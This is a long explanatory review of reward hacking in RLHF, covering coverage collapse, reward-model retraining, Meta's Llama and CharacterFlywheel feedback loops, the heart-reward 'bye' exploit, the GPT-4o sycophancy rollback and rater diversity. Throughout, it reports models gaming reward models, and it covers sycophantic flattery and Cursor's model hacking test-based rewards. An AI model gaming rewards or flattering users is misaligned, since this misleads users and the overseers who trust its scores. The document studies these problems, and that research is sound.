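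Good answers can become rare even when the reward is correct. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, call this coverage collapse. Suppose a policy gives the best answer (reward 1) one time in six, a slightly worse answer (reward 0.9) 70% of the time, and a worthless answer (reward 0) otherwise. The average reward is about 0.80. In the simplest kind of policy-gradient training, the policy's raw score for each answer changes in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This product is 0.034 for the best answer and 0.072 for the runner-up. The runner-up's raw score therefore rises about twice as fast, and at first the best answer becomes less probable.

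In this example, the probability of the best answer soon starts to rise again. But Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which it becomes exponentially small while the average reward keeps rising, and recovery then takes exponentially many training steps. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent this. They fix it by keeping the penalty strong but repeatedly resetting its reference point to the newest policy, so that training proceeds in short steps. The theory assumes a correct reward, so it covers the loss of variety but not the exploitation of a faulty reward model.

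### When continuing can work

A policy can keep improving without a restart when the reward model changes, so Wolf's experiment does not show that restarting is always necessary. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) continued their policies through two changes of reward model and still improved them. They collected no new comparisons and instead retrained the reward model on the old ones, giving more weight to pairs of answers that had become more probable under the current policy.

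With a 1-billion-parameter policy on Reddit summaries, ordinary PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The new method won 71.4% of the time after one retraining and 73.6% after two, averaged over three seeds. With a 6.9-billion-parameter policy and a different training algorithm, the win rate rose from 64.9% to 78.6% and then 79.8%, in one run each. Gains on a chat dataset were smaller, at two to four points.

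The reweighting may account for little of the improvement, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that a team can get the benefits of fresh comparisons without collecting them. Each time Ackermann and colleagues changed the reward model, they also moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the current policy. In a single run on summaries, that step alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Adding the reweighted reward model brought it to 68.6% after one retraining and 71.7% after two, but different seeds of the same method can differ by two or three points.

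The weights were also nearly equal, because the team raised each probability ratio to the power of 0.001 to keep a few pairs from dominating the fit. A pair that had become a million times more probable counted only about 1.4% more. Unlike fresh comparisons, reweighting also can't supply judgements about kinds of answers that are absent from the old data.

Ackermann's policies had probably drifted less before each retraining than Wolf's because their KL penalty was 500 times as strong, although differences in reward scale make that comparison rough. The six policies that Wang, Zhang and colleagues continued training had exploited their reward model for 600 steps, but their answers still varied. For example, only 39% ended with a summary. When the researchers changed the reward model's preferences, the policies changed their use of headings, lists and summaries. The covariance formula correctly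 predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which it gave a consistent forecast. So a policy that has exploited one reward model can still respond to a new one if its answers still vary.

However, early results after such a change can mislead. After 30 steps, the formula was good at ranking the researchers' artificial changes by how much they reduced the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score. By step 200, that ranking had reversed, but three real upgrades of the reward model kept their order.

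Returning to an intermediate checkpoint would keep more progress than a full restart. *Long-MDR* (2026), a method for training research agents, does this when entropy keeps falling while the reward stops improving. It resumes from the last checkpoint before the collapse, with a lower learning rate and a stronger incentive for variety. In RLHF, though, the reward model's score can keep rising during exploitation, so a method that waits for the reward to level off might not detect the problem.

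Because each round restarted training in full, Wolf's final policy drew on four rounds of labels but was trained for only 6,000 steps, the same as the first. The other 18,000 steps contributed only the answers that the gold model compared. Even a perfect reward model could improve the policy only as far as 6,000 steps allowed, so this limit may partly explain the flattening after three rounds. The restarts also make the experiment a poor test of Gao and colleagues' formula for predicting the gain from k rounds, which adds up the distances of successive rounds as if each policy continued from the last.

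### The mismatch that averages hide

With pooled data and restarts, the gap between the average scores of the reward model and the gold model narrowed from round to round. But two sets of scores can have the same average and still differ in ways that matter for training, because a policy under strong optimisation moves towards the highest scores, which may belong to only a few answers.

Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the full distributions with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They first rescaled both models' scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then measured how similar scores are within each set and between the two sets:

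MMD² = average k(proxy, proxy) + average k(gold, gold) − 2 × average k(proxy, gold)

"Proxy" stands for the trained reward model's scores. The function k is close to 1 when two scores are nearly equal and close to 0 when they are far apart. MMD is zero if the two distributions are identical.

Suppose the gold model gives half of the answers a score of +1 and the other half −1, while the reward model gives a tenth of them +3 and the rest −1/3. Both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so these statistics don't distinguish them. But with k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), the MMD² between them is about 0.28. The reward model gives a few answers extreme scores, and strong optimisation would make those answers common.

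MMD fell at first as each policy moved towards the kind of answer in the reward model's training data. It rose again at large KL distances in all four rounds, most steeply in the first. The later reward models were more accurate for longer, but each policy eventually moved beyond the answers its reward model had learned from. Some overoptimisation remained in the gold scores after four rounds under every configuration.

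MMD compares the two sets of scores without checking which answer received which score, so a reward model can have low MMD and still judge answers badly. If the gold model scored half the answers +1 and half −1, a reward model that reversed every score would have an MMD of zero. In the final round, the latest-only reward model had consistently low MMD, yet policies trained with it scored below those trained with pooled data.

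More rounds might not remove the remaining mismatch either. An appendix to the paper describes a reward model that would be stable under retraining, meaning that if a team trained a policy against it, collected comparisons of that policy's answers and retrained, they would get the same reward model back. Earlier mathematical work guarantees steady progress towards such a reward model under several conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. PPO can turn a small change in scores into a large change in behaviour, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

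### How far the result carries over

One gold model supplied all the labels and also scored the results, so the experiment involved no disagreement between raters and no human error. Like other simulations of this kind, it can't show how well new comparisons correct biases that raters share.

The models were also very small, and nobody seems to have repeated the four-round experiment at a larger scale. Gao's team had found that policy size hardly affected where the gold score peaked, which was one of Wolf's reasons for using a small policy. But increasing the reward model from 70 million to 160 million parameters changed how well some of the methods compared with pooled data, so the ranking could change again with reward models a hundred times as large.

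A stronger KL penalty may matter as much as size. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), Wang, Du and colleagues trained policies with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters for one long round, using a penalty of 0.005, which is 50 times Wolf's. Their gold score was the average score from two 8-billion-parameter reward models. The gold score stopped improving but didn't collapse, and in one run it peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat. The score from the reward model used in training kept rising, and by the end, 41% to 66% of its gain was not matched by a gain in the gold score.

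With the penalty loosened to 0.001, the gold score fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 under penalties of 0.01 and 0.05. These declines are small and come from single runs, but they suggest that the weak penalty caused part of the collapse in Wolf's first round. With a stronger penalty, retraining might mostly help the score get past a plateau.

Newer work on more demanding tasks has also found faults that remain after retraining. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. When they trained on the reward model alone, its score kept rising but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. In their method, a language model reads the policy's answers during training and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward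 model seems to encourage. Even after they retrained the reward model on the habits they had discovered, adding penalties during training still improved the results.

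## Deployed chat models retrained on successive batches of feedback

Companies have retrained chat models on far more than four batches of feedback, using people's judgements instead of a gold model's scores. The developers of the three systems below were building products, and none kept a control group without fresh data. Their accounts can show how quickly a reward model went out of date and which faults reached users, but not how much reward hacking the fresh data prevented.

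### Llama 2 and its fourteen weekly batches

Meta released Llama 2-Chat, an assistant with up to 70 billion parameters, in 2023. The accompanying paper, *Llama 2* (2023), reports that raters supplied 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356. Meta kept adding raters, and the raters got faster, so the last three weeks produced 45% of the total. Anthropic had collected data on a similar weekly schedule a year earlier, but Meta's last batch alone was about eleven times as large as all of Anthropic's online data.

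For each comparison, a rater wrote a prompt and chose between answers from two variants of the model. Meta also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The raters marked how strongly they preferred their choice.

Meta gathered new comparisons before each round of tuning, because the reward model's accuracy could otherwise drop quickly as the policy changed. The team trained five successive versions of the policy, one for roughly every three batches of comparisons.

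Meta kept using its older data. Its final reward model for helpfulness learned from all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus an equal amount of other data from Meta's safety comparisons and public datasets. The public datasets held about 1.5 million comparisons, including Anthropic's from 2022 and Stiennon's Reddit summaries, and none of them involved Llama 2-Chat's own answers. Meta kept the public data because it hadn't made the reward model worse and might help it generalise and prevent reward hacking, though Meta reported no test of whether it did.

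The policy also needed old data. Until the fourth version, Meta trained it only by rejection sampling, that is, on answers chosen by best-of-n sampling. Meta trained version 3 only on version 2's answers, and the model got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming verse. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions. It says this solved the problem but gives no figures.

To check for drift, the team also scored its policies with a more general reward model trained on public datasets. The two sets of scores didn't diverge, as they should have if the policies were exploiting Meta's own reward models. The team suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason. This check has an advantage over Anthropic's split-data test because the general reward model was trained on data from different raters. It wasn't fully independent of Meta's main reward models, though, since they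 had also been trained on public data.

Gentle optimisation could explain the lack of divergence equally well. Most versions used only rejection sampling. When Meta added PPO, it ran the algorithm for only 200 to 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the KL penalty was 50 times as strong as in Wolf's simulation.

Meta's reward models still rated its policies more favorably than outside judges did. They preferred Llama 2-Chat to ChatGPT by a wider margin than GPT-4 did, although GPT-4 also gave the latest version a win rate above 60%. Human judges preferred the largest Llama 2-Chat in 36% of comparisons and ChatGPT in 32.5%, and called the rest ties. The human judges saw different prompts, so we can't treat the gap between their results and the reward models' as a measure of reward hacking, but Anthropic's reward model had overestimated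 progress in the same way.

Individual comparisons also became less informative over time. As the answers improved, raters more often marked one as only negligibly better, or said they were unsure. On such pairs, the helpfulness reward model agreed with the rater 54.7% of the time, compared with 80.7% when the rater thought one answer was significantly better. Even so, reward-model accuracy was still rising as the data accumulated. Later batches brought newer answers, harder prompts and more raters together, so their effects can't be separated in the paper's results.

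Meta used a similar routine for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new comparisons. In each round, the team trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO. One possible reason is that DPO fits the policy directly to the compared answers, so old answers may make it behave more like earlier models.

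### How quickly a reward model went out of date

A later Meta project measured how well each reward model predicted the next batch of comparisons. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built 15 versions starting from Llama 3.1, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight between then and April 2025.

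After each deployment, the team sampled real conversations, filtered them for privacy and safety, and removed near-duplicates. No character could supply more than 3% of the sample. Trained annotators then ranked the two answers in each pair by how engaging they were. In "static" chats, they read an existing conversation and judged the final answers. In "interactive" chats, they talked to the character themselves and judged the answers at each turn. The answers came from a pool of policies or from a model prompted to write an alternative.

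At each stage, the team trained a reward model on all the data collected so far and tested it on individual batches. The table compares each reward model's accuracy on the next batch with the accuracy of the next reward model, which had been trained on that batch.

| New batch (2024) | Static chats, before training on the batch | Static chats, after | Interactive chats, before | Interactive chats, after |
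|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| 18 November | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| 29 December | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

An existing reward model judged only 56% to 62% of preference pairs correctly on static chats, and it did barely better than chance on interactive chats. Training on the new batch raised accuracy by 12 to 17 percentage points.

Anthropic's experiment lacked this before-and-after measurement, so the difficulty of telling good answers apart could by itself explain why its reward model was less accurate on later answers. That can't be the main explanation here, because the updated reward models predicted the new static comparisons about as well as the old ones.

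The amount of data doesn't explain the improvement either. The October reward model had trained on one more batch of old comparisons than the September model. Yet it was no better at predicting the comparisons from November's static chats (55.7% against 55.8%), and slightly worse on December's (55.5% against 57.5%).

The September reward model, however, scored 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% on the next three static batches, so nearly all the loss came at once. If the policy's slow change were the only cause, the scores should have fallen steadily. Nie and colleagues think that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences. The conversations and some of the questions for annotators also changed over time, and the mix of models writing the answers probably did too. For example, a reward model might have learned which model's style annotators liked in October, which would help little once other models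 were writing the answers.

The accuracy after training could also be somewhat inflated. The team kept evaluation conversations separate from training conversations when it tested reward-model win rates, but it doesn't report doing the same for the batch results.

For reward hacking, the low accuracy before retraining matters more. If the reward model used to train a new policy was right only about 56% of the time on the next batch, it was poor at judging the kind of answer that policy was about to produce. Retraining restored the accuracy each time, but only on data already collected. The batches were 25 to 41 days apart.

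### The version that overfitted

Version 12 was a clear case of overoptimisation. Nie's team used reward models to compare each new version's answers with the previous version's. Successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic, which came from Meta's testers and contractors. In a live test, one of the team's two engagement measures was flat and the other fell by 2.9%.

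Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had moved into a region where the reward model was unreliable. They now treat a gap between the internal and user win rates as a warning, and aim for a win rate of about 60%, with a limit of 65%. The limit restricts how far the policy can exploit one reward model before the team collects new comparisons. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement improved again. However, the threshold is only a rough guide because it is based on one failure and three successes.

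Versions 11 and 12 also used far more emojis than earlier ones. The live test of version 11 revealed no problem. That version was one of the most successful releases, with an 18.2% gain on the measure that later fell. The team reduced the emojis in later versions by changing the annotation guidelines and the mix of data. Collecting more judgements under the old guidelines might not have reduced them.

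In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so adding them could not raise the reward. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this rise to the conversation history, because language models tend to copy the style of earlier messages. They now clean up the training prompts as well.

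Targeted comparisons worked better when the problem was a gap in the data. The reward model favoured English answers even when the user had written in Hindi, and the policy often replied in English. The team collected extra comparisons to correct this bias and added examples of the failure to the policy's training data. On a difficult test set, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. Because the team made both changes, it is unclear how much of the drop came from the comparisons.

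### What the live tests measured

In each live test, Meta randomly assigned some users to the new version and others to the current one for seven days. It measured "breadth", the average share of periods in which a user was active, and "depth", the average amount of activity among those who used the product. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

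Some of the gains came from changes other than preference data. For example, adding image generation to version 9 raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version. In another test, changing the reinforcement learning algorithm added about 1.5%.

People may spend longer with a chatbot because they enjoy its company, because it flatters them, or because it takes several attempts to get a useful answer, so higher engagement doesn't mean that the answers were better. The team's other results were mixed. Unnecessary refusals on user traffic fell from more than 20% to less than 5%, but version 7 scored 50.5% on MATH, a test of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model of the same size.

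Before the launch, the team also had people compare successive versions directly. These evaluators preferred the newer version 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the reward models' figures for the same upgrades were 53.6% to 57.6%. By this measure, each upgrade was a small improvement, but smaller than the reward models' figures suggested.

One live test isolated the effect of fresh prompts. The team trained two copies of the same model, one on users' recent conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. The copy trained on recent prompts gained 10.6% in depth and 1.6% in breadth over the other. The experiment didn't vary the age of the comparisons used to train the reward model, so we can't tell from it how much those contributed.

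### Why reactions from users differ from paid comparisons

Meta's users also left thumbs-up and heart reactions, which are much cheaper to collect than annotators' rankings. Nie's team trained models to predict these reactions but decided not to use them directly in reinforcement learning, because a policy could exploit them too easily. Users often saved their thumbs-up for the final answer, even when an earlier clarifying question had been useful. They also reacted at the end of a conversation, where compliments and good wishes are common.

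Paid raters compare two answers to the same prompt, follow instructions for choosing between them, and judge every pair, whereas users usually see one answer, apply their own standards, and nearly always move on without reacting. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found that users of Meta's general assistant gave a heart to about one message in a thousand. Many of the answers that received no heart were also ones that people liked.

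Comparisons also control for much of the context. Two answers to the same message come at the same point in the conversation, when the user is in the same mood, so neither timing nor mood can explain why a rater preferred one of them. Reactions to single messages don't control for these factors. Suppose users give hearts to 1% of closing messages and 0.1% of all others, regardless of content. If only closing messages include the word "bye", messages with "bye" will get hearts ten times as often as messages in mid-conversation, even though the word has no effect on users' reactions.

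Han's team ran into a version of this problem. It trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. It then tested three policies on live users, with at least a million prompts each:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
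| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The policy with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. Both policies trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

These policies did get more hearts from real users, as the reward model had predicted. Its average scores also had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the actual rate of hearts across ten earlier models that the team hadn't optimised for hearts. New reactions might have corrected part of the problem by showing that goodbyes in mid-conversation earn few hearts. But they would probably have confirmed the general preference for cheerful answers, even where those answers were less helpful. The team didn't train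 on a second round of reactions, and judged the smaller weight to be the better balance.

### GPT-4o's April 2025 update

A month before Han's paper appeared, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of two accounts OpenAI published within a week, reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

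The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

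OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Neither account names the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as the sole cause.

Weakening one reward can change a policy's behaviour even if every reward model stays the same. Suppose the primary reward takes 1 point off a flattering answer and the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings adds 2. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it raises the total by 0.2 points, and training will make flattery more common. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI hasn't published its own, but they illustrate how several modest changes could turn a net penalty for flattery into a net reward.

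The tests before launch gave little warning of sycophancy. Offline evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, and users in small live tests seemed to like the new version. In such tests, OpenAI usually measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. If a policy has learned to earn thumbs-ups, it will tend to score well on a test that counts them. None of the evaluations required for launch tested specifically for sycophancy.

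Some expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable test results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night, to reduce the harm quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

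User feedback therefore contributed to the problem and also helped to reveal it. People who give a pleasant answer a thumbs-up may still object to seeing the same flattery every day, but the training signal recorded only the thumbs-up. OpenAI said that it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily, add tests for sycophancy, and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the live tests look good. Laboratory studies have examined how often raters prefer flattering or misleading answers.

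### How developers collect preferences in 2026

Professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular language models, according to Lambert. A developer usually hires a specialist company to find and manage the raters, and the two agree on detailed written instructions. A small contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks. The developer uses the early batches partly to calibrate the instructions, and expects to discard more data from them than from later batches.

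Collection schedules can make it hard to keep preference data fresh. Suppliers plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, and developers have to book raters for mathematics or programming well in advance. If the new policy isn't ready on time, the raters may end up comparing answers from a model the team has little confidence in. Data also often goes stale when a team can't use it promptly.

Developers also collect preferences inside their products, by showing a user two answers or asking for a thumbs-up. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company uses this feedback to train its models or only to evaluate them. As of 2026, no openly available model has come with both its complete human preference data and a description of how the developer collected it.

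Developers now use AI feedback and automatic checks alongside human comparisons. In AI feedback, a language model judges the answers, as in Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*. Nobody outside the companies knows how developers balance AI and human preferences when training the latest models. Automatic checks work when a program can verify the result, such as the answer to a mathematics problem or whether a poem follows a stated rule. People still write many of the prompts and the hardest tasks.

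Programming assistants combine automatic checks with feedback from use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in March 2026 that it was training its Composer model on users' responses to the model's work. One cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions a day. Cursor says it works quickly because older data would increase the risk of overoptimisation, which is much the same reason Meta gave for its weekly batches. In live tests of Composer 1.5, its edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. A pleasant tone is less likely to win this kind of approval than to win a heart emoji, but Cursor warns that models are good at reward hacking.

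Cursor trained Composer 2.5, released two months later, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one type of task, the model must rebuild a feature deleted from a working program and is rewarded if the program's tests pass. That reward involves no human preferences, yet Cursor found that training on such tasks at a large scale also led to unexpected reward hacking.

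## What a wider pool of raters can and cannot correct

Suppose every judgement contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1, plus a bias of 0.3 that all raters share. Averaging 10,000 judgements shrinks the random error to 1/√10,000, or 0.01, but the bias stays at 0.3. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a bias of 0.3 in an answer's favour makes raters choose it over an equally good rival 57% of the time. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, the optimal policy would then multiply that answer's probability relative to the rival by 20.

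The number of raters matters as well as the number of judgements. Suppose raters also have personal leanings, such as a fondness for bulleted lists, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If 20 people make 500 judgements each, their leanings leave an error of about 0.5/√20, or 0.11, and more judgements from the same 20 people won't reduce it. If 2,000 people make five judgements each, the error falls to about 0.01. A wider pool would have reduced the effect of individual quirks in Anthropic's early data, most of which came from a few prolific workers. It would not have reduced a bias that all raters share, such as the 0.3 above.

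*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that working conditions could give raters a shared bias even without shared opinions. For example, raters under sustained stress might start to prefer warmer, more validating answers, and colleagues under the same conditions might shift in the same direction. If those conditions gave the errors of any two judgements a correlation of even 0.01, 10,000 judgements would be only as informative as about 99 independent ones. Checking whether raters agree wouldn't reveal the problem, because raters with the same bias tend to agree. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but presents no new data, and most of the public evidence about strain comes from content moderators, not from people who compare answers.

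### One score for people who want different things

Raters also differ because they want different things, in which case there is no single true score that averaging their ratings could recover. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following.

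The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of users and +10 to the other 20%. Mentioning the grant is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2 on average. But a comparison records only which answer a person prefers, so the answer without the grant wins 80% of the time. The reward model learns a gap of 1.39 points in that answer's favour, and with β at 0.1, the optimal policy lowers the odds of mentioning the grant by a factor of about a million.

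More raters drawn from the same population would leave the 80% unchanged. Recruiting more low-income students until they made up 40% of the pool would reduce the factor from a million to about 58, but the reward model would still give a higher score for leaving the grant out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare all pairs of answers equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. This can differ from majority rule. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time but always beats C, so it averages 70% to A's 60%, and the reward model puts B first. If the developers never show raters answer C, A comes first. The choice of answers to compare can therefore decide which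 group's favorite the reward model ranks first, even when the raters stay the same.

Another of their theorems shows that the reward model usually still ranks answers by their average value to people if the effects of hidden context on different answers are independent and follow the same distribution, as with ordinary carelessness. Without such a condition, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover that ranking, even from unlimited data, because comparisons don't record how much each choice matters to the rater. Raters also have a reason to misreport their preferences under the Borda count, for instance by voting against a strong rival of the answer they favour. This could become a problem if a developer lets anyone join its pool.

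### Mixed instructions as an exploitable fault

Hidden context can also make a reward model easier to exploit. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied this using Anthropic's 2022 data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A reward model trained on both sets gets no information about which instruction the rater followed in a given comparison. The team tested several reward models on pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help).

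| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row shows their remedy, a reward model that predicts a range of scores that different raters might give, instead of a single score. Training then uses a value near the bottom of that range. Suppose half of the raters would give an answer +3 and the other half −3, while everyone would give a second answer 0. Both answers average 0, but the cautious score is about −3 for the first and 0 for the second, so a policy would learn to avoid the divisive one. Using the low value was essential, because the same model scored the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time when the team used its average score.

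The experiment tested reward models on prepared answers and didn't train a policy to exploit those models. The method also depends on disagreement in the data. If the same trick fools nearly all raters, the predicted range is narrow and the cautious score is almost as high as the average.

### The minority's share of the data

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single reward model can't fit every group when groups have different preferences. The paper's lower bound on the mismatch between the reward model and a group's preferences is higher when those preferences are more distinctive and when the group supplies a smaller share of the data.

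Suppose two groups of raters disagree about answers A and B. The majority, 80% of raters, chooses A 90% of the time, and the minority chooses B 90% of the time. The pooled data favours A 74% of the time, which gives A a lead of 1.05 points. A reward model for the majority alone would put A 2.20 points ahead, and one for the minority alone would put A 2.20 points behind. The pooled lead is therefore off by 1.15 points for the majority and 3.24 for the minority. Collecting ten times as many comparisons in the same proportions would not change these errors.

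In their larger experiment, the team used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with conflicting preferences. They varied the ratio of the groups and tested how well one reward model predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

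At a majority-to-minority ratio of 2:1, the reward model was already slightly less accurate than chance for the minority. Accuracy rose less for the majority than it fell for the minority, so overall accuracy also dropped, from 68.6% at 1:1 to 56.8% at 10:1.

Chakraborty and colleagues propose training several reward models. They assign each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrain the models on their assigned raters, and repeat until the groups settle. They then train the policy for whichever group it currently serves worst. Judging by the minority group's standards, GPT-4 preferred the resulting policies to the starting model 55.6% to 60% of the time across three datasets. It preferred policies trained on a single reward model, with a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority, only 45% to 46% of the time. Each test used only 50 prompts, so the sampling error on any one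 figure is about 7 points, but the policies trained with several reward models did better on all three datasets.

The result concerns whose preferences the reward model represents, not how long the model stays reliable under optimisation. A policy that writes what the majority wants isn't exploiting an error in the model's estimate of majority preferences, but to the minority the outcome looks much like reward hacking, because the score rises while their satisfaction falls.

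### Who disagrees about what

How much this matters in practice depends on how much real raters disagree. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk et al., 2024) contains ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who talked to 21 language models about topics they chose. They all spoke English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

Participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed on whether a model should reflect their values, which had an average rating of 54 and widely spread answers. Disagreement also persisted when people asked the same thing. In one cluster of near-identical prompts, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists.

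The models' rankings also depended on who rated them. One model placed seven positions lower among participants in Asia than in the full sample, and another placed seven higher among those in Africa. Some of this is noise, because even random samples of 100 people from the whole pool produced quite different rankings.

Kirk and colleagues also varied the number and mix of raters. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people, let each group pick its favourite model, and measured how much the wider population liked the choice. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model the population liked less. In the American sample, groups made up only of men generally chose worse for the population than representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white participants appeared to choose slightly better for the overall population, but worse for everyone who wasn't white. Even the most popular model in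 the American sample was a participant's first choice out of four only 45% of the time.

Wider recruitment also has little effect if raters must choose among answers that are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers that leaned towards traditional or secular values, or towards security or self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country, but nearly all the English answers from 21 language models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

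A religious rater who sees four secular answers to a question about grief can't express a preference for a religious one. Only 15% of sets of four answers sampled in the usual way included at least one that expressed traditional values. Asking a single model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%.

The team then tested whether models could learn a given set of values from such data. They trained models on PRISM's prompts, with GPT-4o choosing the winning answers according to those values. The fine-tuned models usually did little better than chance against their starting versions when trained on ordinary answers, even the original ones from 21 different models. They won around 70% to 90% of the time when trained on answers that one model had written to differ from each other. Because GPT-4o also judged the results, the experiment shows that the choice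 of answers matters for learning a known preference, but not that a diverse group of people would have supplied equally clear labels.

Differences between countries don't always matter for training. *CompanionSim* (2026) reports that raters in four countries gave chatbots quite different ratings overall, with the highest in Nigeria, but found no significant differences in how they reacted to companionship behaviour. When raters compare two answers, a general tendency to rate chatbots highly cancels out because it applies to both. A shared reaction to one kind of behaviour can still affect which answer they prefer, so if a developer regarded that reaction as a mistake, recruiting in all four countries would probably reproduce it.

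*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) gives another reason not to assume that raters from different demographic groups will judge differently. Its 550 raters chose between courses of action in everyday scenarios, and the share of choices that expressed a given trait was similar across demographic groups. But these shares are averages over many scenarios, so two groups could have the same average and still disagree about particular cases.

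None of these studies measures how rater diversity affects reward hacking. That would require collecting the same number of comparisons of the same answers from narrow and wide pools, training policies for a long time against the reward model from each pool, and having separate raters find the point where quality starts to fall. PRISM's groups only chose among 21 finished models, which is far weaker optimisation than reinforcement learning. Chakraborty's team varied the mix of raters, but measured how well the results suited each group, not reward hacking. A wider pool is therefore expected to reduce the effect of individual raters' quirks only because averaging should dilute them, and the size of this benefit in a real training run is still unclear.

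### What careful people miss

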